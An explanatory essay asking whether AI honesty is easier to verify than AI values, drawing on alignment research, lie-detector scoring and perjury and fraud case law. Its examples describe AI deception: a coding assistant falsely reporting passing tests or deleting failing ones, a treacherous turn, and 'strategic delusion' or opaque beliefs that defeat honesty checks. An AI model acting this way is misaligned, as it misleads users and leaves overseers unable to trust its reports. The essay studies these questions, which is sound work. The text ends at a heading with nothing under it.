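# Whether AI honesty is easier to verify than AI values

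## What verifying honesty and verifying values each require

People would like to verify an AI system's honesty and values before they rely on it for important work. An honest system says only what it believes. A system's values, or goals, are what it would pursue across situations, including ones it has not met. Some researchers hold that honesty is easier to check, because a lie can contradict a known fact, something else the system has said or later events, whereas values show only in choices, most of which nobody has observed. Others reply that a false statement is a lie only if the system believed otherwise, and that finding out what a system believes is as hard as finding out what it wants. If people could verify an AI's honesty without first knowing its values, they could learn about its values by asking.

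### Language models

The debate is mostly about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. Developers first run it over an enormous body of human writing, adjusting the numbers a little whenever it predicts badly, until it can continue almost any text plausibly. They then train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score its answers and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No one writes beliefs or aims into the model directly. If it has any, they came from this training, and its developers have to find out what they are.

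Researchers can examine more than a model's answers. As a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with access to the network can record these, but people have to work out what they represent. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is in ordinary language and often revealing, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

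### Truthful, honest and undeluded

Take a coding assistant, a language model that writes software. A programmer asks it whether the code it has just written passes its tests (small programs that check whether the code does what it should), and it answers that all the tests pass. Whether that answer was true, whether the assistant believed it and whether the assistant had its facts right are separate matters. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), a group based mostly at Oxford, wrote a formula for each in *Truthful AI*. Here S is any statement, ∀S means "for every S", and the arrow means "implies":

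- Truthful: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ is_true(S)). Whatever the system states is true.
- Undeluded: ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ is_true(S)). Whatever the system believes is true.
- Honest: ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S)). Whatever the system states, it believes.

The table applies them to the assistant's answer that all the tests pass.

| What the tests do | What the assistant believes | Truthful? | Honest? | Undeluded? |
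|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | They pass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fail | They pass (it misread the log) | No | Yes | No |
| Fail | They fail | No | No | Yes |
| Pass | They fail (it read an old log) | Yes | No | No |

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. By that definition, the assistant lies in both rows where it believes the tests fail, though in the bottom row its statement happens to be true. Smith and colleagues use the term "strategic deception", which also requires an attempt to create a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet say what AI systems believe, so they define an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little regard for truth. That definition could cover the assistant that misread the log, if its training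 had rewarded favorable test reports whether or not they were accurate.

A system that is honest (it states only what it believes) and undeluded (it believes only what is true) is also truthful (it states only what is true). A false statement therefore shows that the system is dishonest, deluded, or both, but not which.

In practice, truthfulness and freedom from delusion come in degrees, since nobody can say or believe very much without sometimes being wrong. Evans and colleagues think full honesty may be achievable, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which also proves conditions under which honest and truthful answers differ, explains why. Honesty depends on the agent's own picture of the world, so an agent with limited knowledge can still be honest. The assistant may not know whether the tests pass, but it can always say that it doesn't know. A system that believes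 nothing and states nothing also satisfies all three formulas, so anyone who wants a useful honest system has to ask for informative answers as well.

The table stipulates what the assistant believes. With a real model, somebody has to find out, and it is not obvious what they should look for. A workable definition of a belief is an internal state that represents how things are and guides what the system does. Evans and colleagues expect a good method of ascribing beliefs to predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently, and to correspond in some natural way to the computations behind that behaviour. Whether today's models have such states is disputed. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that "since the model is a big black box, we can't infer its beliefs" (quoted in *Decoding Alignment*, 2025), and measured truthfulness instead. Partly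 for the same reason, Evans and colleagues propose that society hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty.

Values are also hard to verify, because different values can produce the same behavior. Suppose one coding assistant wants the code to work and another wants to please the programmer. Both act the same way while the tests pass. Their behavior differs only when the tests fail and the programmer is unlikely to look, and even then the second assistant may report the failure if it expects the programmer to find out.

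### The case that honesty is easier to verify

The argument for an asymmetry runs roughly as follows.

1. Statements are discrete, and people can check them against known facts, against each other and against later events.
2. Honest answering has one intended behaviour for every question, which is to report what the system believes. Good decisions have no such single standard.
3. Honesty has a reference point inside the system, against which an auditor can compare what the system says.
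4. Values cover choices that nobody has observed, including some that nobody could safely arrange to observe.
5. So honesty is easier to verify than values.

The programmer can check the coding assistant's statements by running the tests herself, by asking which tests it ran and how long they took and seeing whether the answers are consistent, or by using the code and seeing whether it breaks. Evans and colleagues add that statements are easier to check at scale. Sentences in a human language are a small and orderly part of all the things an AI system can do, and a system has to use languages people already know if they are to understand it. Fairly simple software can therefore pick out its statements, sort them by topic and match some of them against reference texts, and paid human checkers can judge some of the rest. An AI that steers a swarm of drones, runs a city's power grid or trades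 for a financial firm has no such constraint, and judging whether its actions are safe would often require another sophisticated AI. Evans and colleagues are comparing truthfulness with safety, meaning the avoidance of harm, but defenders of the asymmetry can use the same argument.

The idea of a single intended behaviour comes from a 2021 exchange. In a post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check will also do so where they cannot. In the comments, Jonathan Uesato asked him why honest reports should be expected to carry over to new cases better than good decisions do. The reply, evidently from Christiano, was that there is one uniform way to translate honestly from the model's picture of the world into a human's, but no uniform way to make decisions. An honest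 assistant does the same thing whether the programmer asks about failing tests, a slow database or a missing file. Whether it should rewrite the code, ask for help or ship the product with a known fault depends on the deadline and the stakes, and good programmers would disagree. Uesato granted that honesty might carry over somewhat better in this setting but thought it unlikely to carry over completely.

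*Position* (2026), a paper on the standards to which developers should align AI, defines honesty partly as not producing outputs that the model's own probabilities indicate are false or misleading. This makes honesty "auditable against an internal referent". An auditor rephrases a question in adversarial ways and checks whether the model's expressed confidence matches its internal probabilities or shifts with what the listener seems to want. An assistant would fail if it claimed to be certain that the tests will pass, but only when the programmer sounded hopeful. *Position* claims that there is something definite to compare the model's statements with, not that anyone has solved AI honesty.

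Nothing comparable seems available for values. The worst case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which a system whose goals differ from its owner's behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Until then, its good behaviour would not distinguish it from a system with good goals. Verified honesty would be most useful here. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a system with a strong enough guarantee of truthfulness whether there is any situation in which it would knowingly do something its owner would disapprove of, if the owner knew the relevant facts.

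### The case that it is not

The reply also goes by steps.

1. A false statement may be a mistake.
2. A lie requires a contrary belief, so to prove a lie somebody has to establish what the system believed when it made the statement.
3. Nobody observes a model's beliefs directly. People infer them from behaviour and internal evidence, as they infer goals, and meet the same difficulties.
4. Honesty is itself a disposition. It concerns what the system would say in every relevant situation, and nobody has observed most of those either.
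5. So verifying honesty takes the same kind of knowledge as verifying values, and there is no reason to expect it to be easier.

Mistakes are common. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would repeat that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which some of the people whose writing it imitated believe. Many other cases fall between a mistake and a lie. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose developers had trained it to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice. The model may "know" that the answers are wrong and give them as a reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. Or the training may have taught it that the right answer depends on the user's name, in which case it isn't stating a known falsehood.

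Smith and colleagues' more troubling finding is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Many tests for lying establish a model's belief in one conversation, pressure it in another, and count a contradiction as a lie. The researchers instructed Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini kept answering as Qwen until it was given strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it only to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that it was just following orders. They conclude that the instruction had probably changed its belief about itself. A tester who had earlier recorded that the model "believes" it is Gemini would have counted its answers as lies.

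In other cases the model may not believe the situation is real. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark meant to measure how readily models lie, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility has had a security incident, and the visiting President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that it is, since an actor isn't lying when the audience knows the lines are part of a play. They asked four Google models whether prompts like these were likely to turn up in real use. Larger and newer models mostly answered that they were not, and all but one rated most parts of the benchmark much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues concede that the question itself can influence the answer,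 and that a model may not consider whether a scene is realistic until asked.

The programmer is in a similar position if her assistant reports in one session that the tests fail and in another that they pass. One report may be a lie, or the two prompts may have led the assistant to believe different things. Normally she could find out by asking again in several ways, and Smith and colleagues agree that this is often enough to establish what a model believes. But if the model is keeping up a lie, its answers to follow-up questions may be lies too. She then has to rely on how it behaves in other contexts, which means assuming that its beliefs stay the same across them. Smith and colleagues judge that claims about a model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and that at worst the evidence may not determine a single answer.

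This also weakens the hope of learning an AI's values by asking. Evans and colleagues themselves warn that people may need to be able to examine a system's inner workings to make it truthful about them, in which case they could have examined its goals directly. *The Adaptive Liar*, a working paper in behavioural economics, describes a standing debate over whether honesty is a stable trait even in humans, or whether a person's honesty in one situation is independent of their honesty in another.

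### Catching a lie and certifying honesty

Some of the disagreement arises because "verify" can mean either catching a particular lie or certifying that a system does not lie in any relevant situation. The formula for honesty covers every statement S, so one statement that the system did not believe refutes it, but even a thousand sincere statements would not prove it.

Suppose the assistant writes in its chain of thought that three tests fail and that the programmer probably won't check, then answers that everything passes. That is about as strong as evidence of a lie gets. Smith and colleagues regard a model's explicit statement that it intends to deceive as generally unambiguous. The absence of such a statement proves much less, because a tester who relies on the written reasoning will count as honest any deception the model doesn't write down. Certifying the assistant as honest would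 also require knowing what it says to programmers who never check, and about matters nobody can check.

Christiano's post is about the gap between the two. In his example, a model has learned French and English by predicting text, and people who know no French want to question it about French sentences. They can look up grammar and definitions, so they can train the model to answer accurately about those. They cannot judge tone, so they can only reject answers about it that are implausible or inconsistent with the literal meaning or with each other. Christiano writes that enough of these checks would leave a model that is either telling the truth or "bullshitting very convincingly". He thought it plausible that telling the truth everywhere would be the easiest behavior for the model to learn, and put the chance of a strong positive result in such an experiment at perhaps 50%. Uesato put the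 chance of a negative result at more than 80%, which he called a really rough number. He thought answers could be inaccurate to many different degrees and still be consistent enough to pass the checks.

Verifying values also divides into catching a bad act and certifying good values. Suppose the assistant deletes the three failing tests so that the rest pass. A programmer who finds the deletion in the project's history has caught a bad act, though she may still wonder whether the assistant thought the tests were obsolete. To certify its values, she would have to show that it acts well in all cases, including those she has not seen. A fair comparison is between catching a lie and catching a bad act, or between certifying honesty and certifying good values. Catching a lie is an easier task than certifying good values, so if those two are compared, any difference might come from the tasks rather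 than from honesty and values themselves.

A lie may also be weaker evidence of general dishonesty in a model than in a person. The LessWrong essay *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* argues that models often behave in ways that look dishonest without becoming dishonest as a person would, because they lack a coherent motive. If so, a programmer who catches her AI assistant in one false report has learned that she should check that kind of report, but has learned little about whether its other reports are reliable.

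### How researchers score lie detectors

In this field, a lie detector is any method that uses a model's text, output probabilities or activations to classify its statements as lies or not. Researchers mostly report one of two scores for these detectors.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Suppose the assistant made 100 reports about its tests, of which 10 were lies. A detector flags 6 of the lies and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 honest reports. It has caught 60% of the lies and cleared 90% of the honest reports, so its balanced accuracy is (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 90 times out of 100, compared with 87 for the first detector. Its balanced accuracy would be (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as chance.

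AUROC is for detectors that give each statement a score instead of a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest statements score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first lie outscores all three honest statements and the second outscores two, so the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Unlike balanced accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between "lie" and "honest". With a cut-off of 0.5, the same detector catches one of the two lies and clears two of the three honest statements, for a balanced accuracy of 0.58. With a cut-off of 0.35, it catches both lies and still clears two honest statements, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83.

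Researchers can compute either score only if they already know which statements were lies. Smith and colleagues think the field mainly lacks reliably labeled examples, at least for strategic deception. Both scores also describe only the statements in the test, so even a perfect AUROC is evidence that the detector can catch similar lies, but doesn't prove that the model is honest.

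## How courts prove lying in perjury and fraud cases

Courts have been deciding for centuries whether false statements were lies. Judges and jurors cannot observe what a speaker believed, so they infer it from evidence. They apply a fixed standard of proof, which is "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal cases and usually "more likely than not" in civil ones. Perjury and fraud cases are the clearest examples, because the result often depends on what the speaker believed when making the statement.

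### Perjury and the literal truth

Perjury is, roughly, lying under oath. The general federal offense in the United States is section 1621, in the United States Code's chapter *Perjury* (2024). It has four main elements:

- The speaker has taken an oath before someone with authority to administer it, or has signed a document under penalty of perjury.
- The speaker makes the statement willfully.
- The statement is material, meaning that it could make a difference to the matter in hand.
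- The speaker does not believe the statement to be true.

A perjury conviction carries up to five years in prison. The last element, that the witness does not believe the statement to be true, is close to the definition of honesty used by Evans and colleagues, under which a system states only what it believes. The element covers slightly more than the usual definition of a lie, because it includes a witness who swears to something he neither believes nor disbelieves.

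Perjury depends on what the witness literally said, and a true statement can leave a false impression. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the testimony of Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company was in bankruptcy proceedings. Bronston was under oath when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. When the lawyer asked whether he ever had, Bronston replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months, which was also true. He did not mention that he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and drawn checks on it totaling more than $180,000.

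A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, an appeals court upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. The justices accepted that he may have calculated his answer to evade the question. But the statute covers stating something one does not believe, and they declined to extend it to true statements that imply something one does not believe. In their view, the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston had answered a question about himself with a fact about his company, and asked again. They also did not want jurors guessing whether a witness had meant an unresponsive answer to mislead. Bronston's state of mind mattered only in showing whether he believed the answer he gave.

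Bronston's answers satisfy the honesty formula, since he stated nothing that he did not believe. A coding assistant could mislead in the same way. If a programmer asks whether all the tests pass and it replies that the login tests pass, it has not lied, but she may well think that everything works. The Court noted that the law is stricter about fraud, because people who commit fraud choose and arrange their own statements, whereas the lawyer largely controls what a witness discloses. An auditor questioning an AI is in the lawyer's position and can press for a direct answer. An ordinary user, who mostly reads what the AI volunteers, is closer to a buyer listening to a sales pitch.

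### Two witnesses, or two contradictory oaths

Prosecutors under section 1621 must also prove that the sworn statement was false, and a jury may not convict on the uncorroborated word of one witness. In *Weiler v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to abandon this "two-witness rule". Weiler had been acquitted of breaking wartime price regulations after testifying that he had not bought certain automobile tires. The government then prosecuted him for perjury over that testimony. Several witnesses gave evidence from which a jury could conclude that he had bought the tires, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had refused to tell the jurors about the rule.

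The justices conceded that the rule makes perjury harder to prove. In its favor, they mentioned the danger that people who lose lawsuits will take revenge on the witnesses. They added that equally honest witnesses can remember the same event differently, so a conviction should not rest on "an oath against an oath". However, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes*, an archived guide for prosecutors, independent evidence inconsistent with innocence can stand in for the second witness.

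The guide also lists an exception for statements about the defendant's own state of mind, usually a claim not to remember something. Prosecutors can prove such a claim false by circumstantial evidence alone, which makes sense because nobody else can witness a failure of memory. An AI's statement about its own goals is the same type of statement. Someone who tries to learn an AI's values by asking is therefore relying on statements that, when a human makes them, courts do not require direct evidence to prove false.

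Two contradictory statements can prove that a speaker said something false without proving which one was false. In *Hammer v. United States* (1926), a man named Trinz had sworn in a bankruptcy proceeding that he had lent money to the bankrupt and received a note for it. He later swore at a trial that this was untrue. The U.S. Supreme Court saw only one oath against another, with nothing to support either. It contrasted this with cases in which prosecutors use a defendant's own business dealings, documents and letters to show that an oath was false.

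In 1970 Congress made it easier to prosecute contradictory testimony by adding section 1623, which covers testimony in court and grand jury proceedings and drops the two-witness rule. A witness might tell a grand jury in March that she was at a warehouse on the night of a fire, then tell the trial court in June that she was at home all night. Under section 1623(c), the prosecutor need not specify which statement is false if both are material, recent enough to prosecute and so inconsistent that one must be false. But the witness has a defense if she believed each statement when she made it, for example because she misremembered in March and later checked her diary.

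So Congress let a contradiction establish that a statement was false, but not what the witness believed. Likewise, when a coding assistant contradicts itself from one session to the next, the contradiction shows that it said something false but not what it believed. Courts also read "irreconcilable" strictly. The Department of Justice cites a 1993 case in which an appeals court reversed a conviction because the questions, and so the answers, did not really conflict.

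### Fraud and honest belief

Lawyers call the guilty state of mind in fraud "scienter". The classic English account comes from the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in *Derry v Peek* (1889). Lord Herschell, who gave the leading opinion, held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, careless whether it is true or false. He treated recklessness as a lack of belief, since someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true can have no real belief in it. An honest belief defeats the charge, even if it is careless. A speaker who did not believe the statement commits fraud whatever his motive, even if he meant no harm.

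By this standard, a person in the coding assistant's position would commit fraud if he falsely said that the tests passed, knowing he had never run them, and someone suffered a loss by relying on the statement. He would not need to believe that the tests had failed. Herschell's rule therefore covers people who make things up, whom the usual definition of a lie leaves out.

American securities law went in the same direction. *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) concerned an accounting firm that had audited a brokerage whose president stole from customers through fictitious investment accounts. The customers argued that a careful auditor would have caught him. The Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in this kind of private lawsuit must prove scienter, which it described as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and that carelessness is not enough. It left open whether recklessness could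 be enough, and federal appeals courts have since generally accepted that it can.

Opinions are a harder case, because an opinion can be sincere and wrong. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors in 2005 that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers (Los Angeles Times, 2015), and investors sued. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that a statement of opinion always affirms at least one fact, that the speaker holds the opinion. Omnicare's "we believe" statement would therefore have been untrue if the company had not believed its contracts were legal. The investors did not dispute that Omnicare was sincere, so that part of their case failed. The Court added that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out material facts that conflict with a fair reading of the whole document, and it sent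 the case back to the lower courts on that point.

The most recent of these decisions, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), concerned pharmacies that billed Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programs. The programs often paid no more for a drug than the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. SuperValu ran discount schemes for its customers but reported its higher retail prices. A trial judge ruled that the reports were false but still decided for the company, and an appeals court agreed, on the ground that somebody could reasonably have read "usual and customary" to mean the higher price. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the case depended on what SuperValu itself thought when it submitted the claims. The False Claims Act, which governed the case, covers three states of mind: actual knowledge that a claim is false,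 deliberate avoidance of finding out, and awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false.

In *Derry v Peek*, the Court of Appeal held the defendants liable for an honest belief because it was unreasonable. In SuperValu's case, the appeals court made the opposite mistake. It would have excused a company that thought its claims were false if another company could reasonably have thought them true. Both courts relied on what a reasonable person would believe, which is easier to establish than what the defendant believed. In both cases, the higher court ruled that the defendant's actual belief mattered.

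### What counts as evidence of belief

Nobody can observe a belief, so lawyers try to prove lying with several kinds of indirect evidence. Motive is the weakest on its own, because honest people also profit from what they say, but it explains why someone might have lied. Private documents are usually stronger. If a manager writes to a colleague that a price is wrong and then reports that price to the government, the message records a belief that contradicts the report. Conduct can also be evidence of what someone believed, as when they hide a fact that would matter only if their statement were false.

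The whistleblowers who sued SuperValu relied on this sort of evidence. They argued that the company had received notices explaining that "usual and customary" meant the discounted price, had understood them, and had then tried to keep regulators and contractors from learning about the discounts. SuperValu responded that its internal and external messages showed it believed the sticker price was the right one to report, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Jury Clears SuperValu of Liability in Whistleblower FCA Prescription Pricing Case*.

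In early 2025, a jury found by special verdict that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but had caused the government no damage. SuperValu won because the trial judge had instructed the jurors that the whistleblowers had to prove damage as well, according to Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025), another law firm's account. In November 2025 a judge denied the whistleblowers a new trial, as Bloomberg Law's *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers' Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025) reported. Jurors don't ordinarily give reasons, and "knowingly" in the Act includes recklessness. The verdict therefore doesn't show that SuperValu believed its claims were false, though it does mean the jury rejected an honest mistake as the explanation.

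The quality of a speaker's reasons is also evidence of what he believed. Herschell held that an unreasonable belief can be honest, but added that the grounds for an alleged belief are "a most important test of its reality". If a belief had no reasonable foundation at all, a court might conclude that the speaker never held it. Someone who shuts his eyes to the facts, or purposely avoids inquiring into them, also has no honest belief.

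### From statement to finding in *Derry v Peek*

The statement in *Derry v Peek* appeared in a prospectus, a document inviting people to buy shares. In February 1883 the directors of a Plymouth tramway company announced that a special Act of Parliament gave it the right to use steam power instead of horses, and that they expected this to save a good deal of money. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Act in fact allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which refused it for most of the line. The company failed, and in 1885 Peek sued five directors for deceit.

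The first step was to show that the statement was false, which took little argument. The company could use steam only if the Board agreed, and the prospectus left out that condition. Lord Halsbury, who presided, thought the statement untrue and likely to mislead ordinary investors.

It was harder to decide whether the directors believed their statements, and some of the evidence counted against them. At least two of them, Wilde and Derry, knew that the Act required the Board's consent. All except Wilde had taken money from the company's promoters, which Herschell called most improper and which left them open to suspicion. Lord Bramwell pointed out that men protected against loss by someone else might be less careful about whether their statements were true. The prospectus also gave special prominence to steam power.

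The directors said they had taken the consent for granted. Wilde, a barrister who was also a director of a London tramway company, testified that the Board had seen the plans, including the intention to use mechanical power, before Parliament passed the Act, and had not objected. He thought the consent had practically been given. Pethick compared it to the approval of a new railway, which the Board could not refuse once the company had met its reasonable requirements. Moore had heard the company's solicitors tell the directors that everything was in order for steam. Wakefield had presumed the consent would follow. Derry's evidence was confused, but Herschell took it to mean that Derry had known of the requirement but had not had it in mind when the prospectus went out.

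Herschell believed the directors' testimony for several reasons. The trial judge had watched them testify and believed them without hesitation, and Herschell saw no reason to differ. Their account also fit how business people think. After submitting their plans and obtaining an Act, the directors would naturally remember the Act and treat the Board's consent as a formality. Wilde had also made the same statement without the same motive, so money was a less likely explanation for the others' statements. Herschell concluded that the directors had been mistaken about the Board but had honestly believed what they said.

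The finding is reasonable but not certain. It rests heavily on the directors' own testimony and on a trial judge's impression, which nobody could check. A dishonest board could have issued the same prospectus and given much the same evidence. Halsbury admitted that he was "not altogether satisfied" and would have liked a fuller account of how the prospectus was drafted and why the directors had changed it to give steam such prominence. He went along with the result because the facts were consistent with innocence and Peek had the burden of proving fraud.

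There is also reason for caution about the courts' record in general, because nobody can check verdicts against known answers, as researchers do when they test lie detectors. Court cases show that people can reach decisions about what someone believed that others are willing to act on, but not how often those decisions are right.

### Why a trial does not certify honesty

Bramwell was glad that the decision cleared "five men of good character". Modern American courts try to keep character out of the question of what someone did. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars lawyers from using a person's character to show that he acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion, so a prosecutor may not argue that the defendant is a liar and therefore lied this time. She may use his earlier acts for other purposes, such as showing that he knew a fact or had not made a mistake. For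 example, if a regulator had already corrected a company twice about the same price, that would bear on what the company knew the third time.

Rule 608 allows a little more when the person is a witness. Other witnesses may say that he has a reputation for untruthfulness, or that they consider him untruthful. His own side may present evidence that he is truthful only after someone has attacked his character for truthfulness. A lawyer may be able to ask him about particular lies in his past, but generally cannot introduce other evidence to prove them, except for certain criminal convictions.

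A trial therefore produces findings about particular statements. It may or may not catch a lie, but no court certifies a witness as honest. Weiler's first jury acquitted him, and the government could still prosecute him for what he had told that jury. The long tradition of catching single lies in court gives some support to those who think honesty is easy to verify, but courts have no method of establishing that a person does not lie in general.

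The rules limiting character evidence exist partly because jurors may give past misconduct too much weight, or punish a person for it. Those reasons hardly apply to a language model. An auditor may ask a model thousands of questions and treat the results as evidence of its character, which a prosecutor could not do with a defendant. Whether the results support a conclusion about the model's character depends on how well the tested situations represent untested ones, and the law of evidence doesn't help auditors judge that.

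Courts do not find beliefs much easier to prove than aims. Many crimes, including theft and most forms of murder, require proof of intention, and prosecutors prove it with the same mix of motive, documents and conduct they use to prove a lie. Perjury and fraud are simpler in one respect, because *Bronston* and *Derry v Peek* both limit the central question to whether the speaker believed a given statement. A court can answer that without deciding what else the speaker was trying to achieve. This gives some support to the view that single lies are easier to prove than goals, although the judges in *Bronston* narrowed the question mainly to protect witnesses.

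### Applying the method to an AI

Suppose the coding assistant has reported that all the tests pass, when three of them fail. An auditor who treated the assistant as a court would treat a director would ask whether it believed its report.

In some ways the auditor is much better placed than the House of Lords. She can keep a complete log of what the assistant read and wrote before it answered, whereas Halsbury had no proper history of the prospectus. She can check, for instance, whether the output listing the three failures was in front of the assistant. She can also rerun the conversation, many times if the answers vary, with and without the programmer mentioning that she will run the tests herself. If the assistant admits the failures only when it expects the programmer to check, an ordinary mistake looks less likely. Nobody could reissue the 1883 prospectus to see what the directors would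 have written without the promoters' money, and the closest thing Herschell had to a control was Wilde.

The experiment does not rule out an innocent explanation. The mention of checking may lead the assistant to read the log more carefully, so that it notices the failures in that version and misses them in the other. That would be carelessness, which *Derry v Peek* distinguishes from fraud. She would need further tests to separate the two, such as asking the assistant in both versions to copy out the failing lines before it reports.

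She also lacks a judge's familiarity with the kind of mind being judged. Herschell could infer what the directors probably had in mind because he knew from experience how people can forget such a condition. He could treat money as a motive because most people want it. It is much less clear what an AI is likely to forget or what it stands to gain. In Smith and colleagues' study, Gemini seems to have come to believe that it was a different developer's model because the researchers' instructions said so, which no one would expect of a company director.

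When a court infers what someone believed, it assumes much about what he wanted. The suspicion about four of the directors, and the weight Herschell gave to the fifth, both depend on the assumption that people may lie for money. An auditor who doesn't know an AI's goals can't be sure which statements it has a reason to falsify, so to judge its honesty she may already need the knowledge of its values that she hoped to get by asking. She can reduce this dependence by testing many possible motives in her reruns, but she can't test one that hasn't occurred to her.

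The assistant's chain of thought seems to be the best substitute for private documents, and an admission there would be something like the manager's letter. But a manager's letter is valuable because he wrote it to get something done, relying on what he believed, and often didn't expect an outsider to read it. A model's written reasoning may not reflect its beliefs as faithfully, and reasoning that looks innocent proves little, like the letters of a manager who knew that investigators were reading them.

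Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School argued in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on intention, people might escape responsibility for harm by using an AI to cause it. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards instead. The law could presume that an AI intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could require reasonable care. Either way, the people and companies who build and use the AI would be responsible.

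In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute worry about "careless speech", plausible answers that contain errors, misleading references or biased information, whether or not anyone intended them. They find that existing duties to tell the truth in European law are limited and mostly confined to particular sectors, and they propose a broader duty for the companies that provide the models. This would be a standard of truthfulness, like the negligence standard that Evans and colleagues propose for AI falsehoods, and a court could apply it without determining what a model believes.

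Courts already attribute knowledge to corporations, which have no minds of their own, through the people who work there. SuperValu's beliefs, for example, depended on what its employees knew and wrote. When a chatbot produces a false sentence, there may be no employee who ever considered it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host named Mark Walters sued for defamation in a Georgia state court after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters had not shown that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and it did not have to decide what ChatGPT believed.

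## The 2021 proposal to regulate AI falsehoods instead of AI lies

Mark Walters's case still depended on what OpenAI knew. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues had proposed rules for AI speech that would not depend on anyone's state of mind. They expected conversational AI to make lying easier. One system could hold millions of personal conversations, lying to the people who know least about a topic and telling experts the truth, so that nobody able to spot the falsehood would hear it. A fraudster using software instead of human staff would also have no whistleblowers to worry about.

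They considered requiring AI systems to be honest, and concluded that enforcing honesty alone would not be enough.

### Why honesty alone would not be enough

A developer can make it very difficult to find out what a system believes. A company that wanted its sales assistant to be free to lie could build one so hard to interpret that the concept of belief barely applied to it. Inspectors then could not show that its statements contradicted its beliefs.

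This could also happen without the developer intending it. Suppose a system would earn more reward in training if it could lie freely, but loses reward whenever inspectors catch it contradicting its beliefs. Training then favors versions of the system whose beliefs inspectors cannot read. One remedy would be to certify only systems whose beliefs inspectors can identify. But that would restrict what developers may build and cost them money, so fewer might take part.

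An honesty standard may also have no single speaker to apply to. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely says something that her colleagues know to be false. Suppose the coding assistant is three programs. One runs the tests, another condenses the log into a paragraph, and the third writes to the programmer. The summarizing program drops the three failures for brevity, and the writing program reports that everything passes. The programmer gets a false report, although no program stated anything it did not believe. Under a truthfulness standard, the company that built most of the system could be responsible if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

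Finally, a system can satisfy an honesty standard by believing its own falsehoods. If training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". A developer might also induce it deliberately, then use the system where its delusions mislead customers without causing the system much trouble. This would be easiest if the developer or the system could change a belief for one conversation and then restore it. The idea was speculative in 2021, but Gemini's apparent belief that it was Qwen suggests that some beliefs are about that easy to change.

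False beliefs can make a system worse at its task, though. An assistant that really believed the tests passed would stop fixing the code, and the programmer would eventually notice. The loophole is more serious for beliefs that affect little besides what a system says, such as a sales assistant's belief that a rival's product is unreliable.

These are arguments, not experimental results, and they mostly concern enforcement against developers or systems with a reason to evade the rules. They leave open whether researchers with a developer's full cooperation could catch a model in a lie.

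### Negligent falsehoods

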